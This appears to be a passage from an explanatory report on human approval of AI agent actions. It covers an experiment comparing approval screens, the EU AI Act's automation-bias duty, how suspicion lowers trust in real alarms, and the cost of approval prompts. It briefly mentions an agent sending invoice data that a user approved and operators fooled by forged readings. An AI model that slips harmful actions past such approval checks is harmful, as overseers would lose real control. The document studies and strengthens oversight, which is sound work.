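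The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each group of 20 a different approval screen. Each volunteer judged six harmless and six dangerous requests. The last two screens contained the same facts, but one listed them chronologically and the other joined the relevant ones into a statement, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

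| Approval screen | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People became better at telling the two kinds of request apart, not just more suspicious in general. Their d′, the signal detection measure of this ability, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the stated consequence. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Stating the consequence brought an extra benefit of about 8 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 20-point benefit to a 4-point harm.

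The statement did not help with the hardest cases, where the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such dangerous requests whether they saw the log or the statement. The volunteers also saw only correct statements. In a separate test, the software that would have to find the consequences detected 89% of 120 violations. A user who sees no bad consequence listed may approve the remaining 11% with more confidence than they would have without the statement.

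Consent integrity, which ties an approval to the exact action, would not have protected the invoices, because the agent sent exactly what the user approved. The two defences address different problems, so a careful designer would combine them.

### Awareness as a legal duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used as safety components in products or to make decisions about education or credit. Companies that supply these systems must enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which is known as automation bias.

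The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find the Act's duty on automation bias weak in several ways. It falls on the supplier, who controls the screen and the instructions. But the bias also depends on workload, tiredness and training, and the organisation using the system controls those. The Act requires that organisation to assign competent, trained people to oversee the system, but this requirement does not mention automation bias.

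The duty would also be hard to enforce. One wrong decision does not prove bias, because a careful person can make the same mistake, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. A court would probably have to rely on psychologists to examine the working conditions and records, for instance to find approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the case.

Laux and Ruschemeier warn that suppliers may treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. The third experiment by Vicente and Matute shows that such a notice may have little effect. The EDPS similarly says that a system needs safeguards against operating beyond its limits, even when its operators know those limits. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law already requires more than a notice, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current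 state of research. Testing each oversight arrangement for bias would be the most thorough approach, but they expect little willingness to pay for it.

Even full awareness of automation bias would not have helped the operator in the Israeli power laboratory, because nothing on the screen contradicted the forged readings.

### When doubt spreads to true alarms

Teaching overseers to doubt signals may lead them to doubt real ones. For example, an operator might answer 80% of real alarms and 40% of forged ones before a lesson about forgery, and 60% and 20% after it. The forger then succeeds half as often, but the operator ignores twice as many real dangers. The operator's d′, which measures how well they distinguish real alarms from forged ones, is about 1.1 both before and after, so the lesson has only made them less willing to answer alarms.

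Laux and Ruschemeier raise the same concern about the AI Act, which could push suppliers towards designs that make people reject correct outputs. They think the law may allow these errors in order to keep people in charge. This trade-off is easier to defend when people review loan applications than when they respond to fire alarms.

The experiments give mixed results. Vicente and Matute's warnings did not make people less accurate when the AI was right. But the correct answer was visible in every sample, so participants could doubt the AI and still answer correctly. Earlier experiments that Vicente and Matute cite found that people accepted fewer of an AI's recommendations after reading about its accuracy, whether the wording was positive or negative. Song and Wolfe's driving experiments suggest that people can also distrust a signal more than the evidence justifies. Once false alarms were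 among the errors, participants ignored the warning sounds even in the condition where the sounds were more reliable.

The rarer dangerous requests are, the more time and needless refusals it takes to stop each one with an approval prompt. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and people behave as they did in the invoice experiment, the screen that states consequences would stop about 0.3 more dangerous actions per 1,000 requests than the short description. People would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests and spend nearly five more hours reading. That is about 190 needless refusals and 15 hours of reading for each extra dangerous action stopped. This is worthwhile if the action would have leaked a hospital's records, but not if it would have deleted a temporary file, so it makes sense to use such a screen only for actions that could do serious harm.

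Doubt about a signal does less harm when people can check the signal. In several experiments, people who could compare an unreliable alarm with the raw readings checked most of its alarms instead of ignoring them. The advice to airline crews about terrain warnings helps in a similar way. It tells them which warnings spoofing can cause, which gives them a reason to trust the basic alarm more.
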